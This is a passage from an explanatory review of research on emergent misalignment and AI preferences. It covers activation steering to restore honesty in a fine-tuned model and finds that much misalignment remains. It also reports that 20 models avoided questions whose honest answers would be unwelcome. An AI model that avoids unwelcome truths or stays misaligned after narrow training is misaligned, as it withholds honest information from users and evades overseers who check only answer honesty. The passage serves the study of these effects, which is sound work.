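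The researchers then tried to repair the model by altering its internal activity as it answered, using a direction in that activity that corresponded to honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above where it had started, but misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% or 20.8%. The experiment shows that the direction for honesty survived the financial training and still influenced behaviour. A probe could not have shown that influence, because it reads the network's activity without changing it. But the experiment does not show that the model has a single utility function, since much of the misalignment remained.

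The damage from narrow training is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on the effects of earlier training. They also varied the learning schedule for one kind of narrow training, but no version they tried left the model clearly better aligned while teaching it the material equally well.

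A developer who wants to install chosen values can therefore change a model's values a great deal, but cannot assume that the others will stay the same. To check, the developer has to measure preferences that nobody intended to change. Anthropic publishes some such measurements in the system cards for its Claude models. According to Wang and colleagues, these cover five dimensions of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Trhlik and colleagues note that in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports large shifts in preference depending on who asks and how.

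Developers usually train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest. The models Wang and colleagues tested preferred questions where a good answer could help a great deal, and avoided questions that carried a high risk of harm, as developers would want. But all 20 models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. The figure is approximate because it relies on the models' own labels for such questions, and the models agreed only moderately about these labels. A developer who checked only whether a model's answers were honest could miss this preference, because it affects which questions the model chooses to answer.
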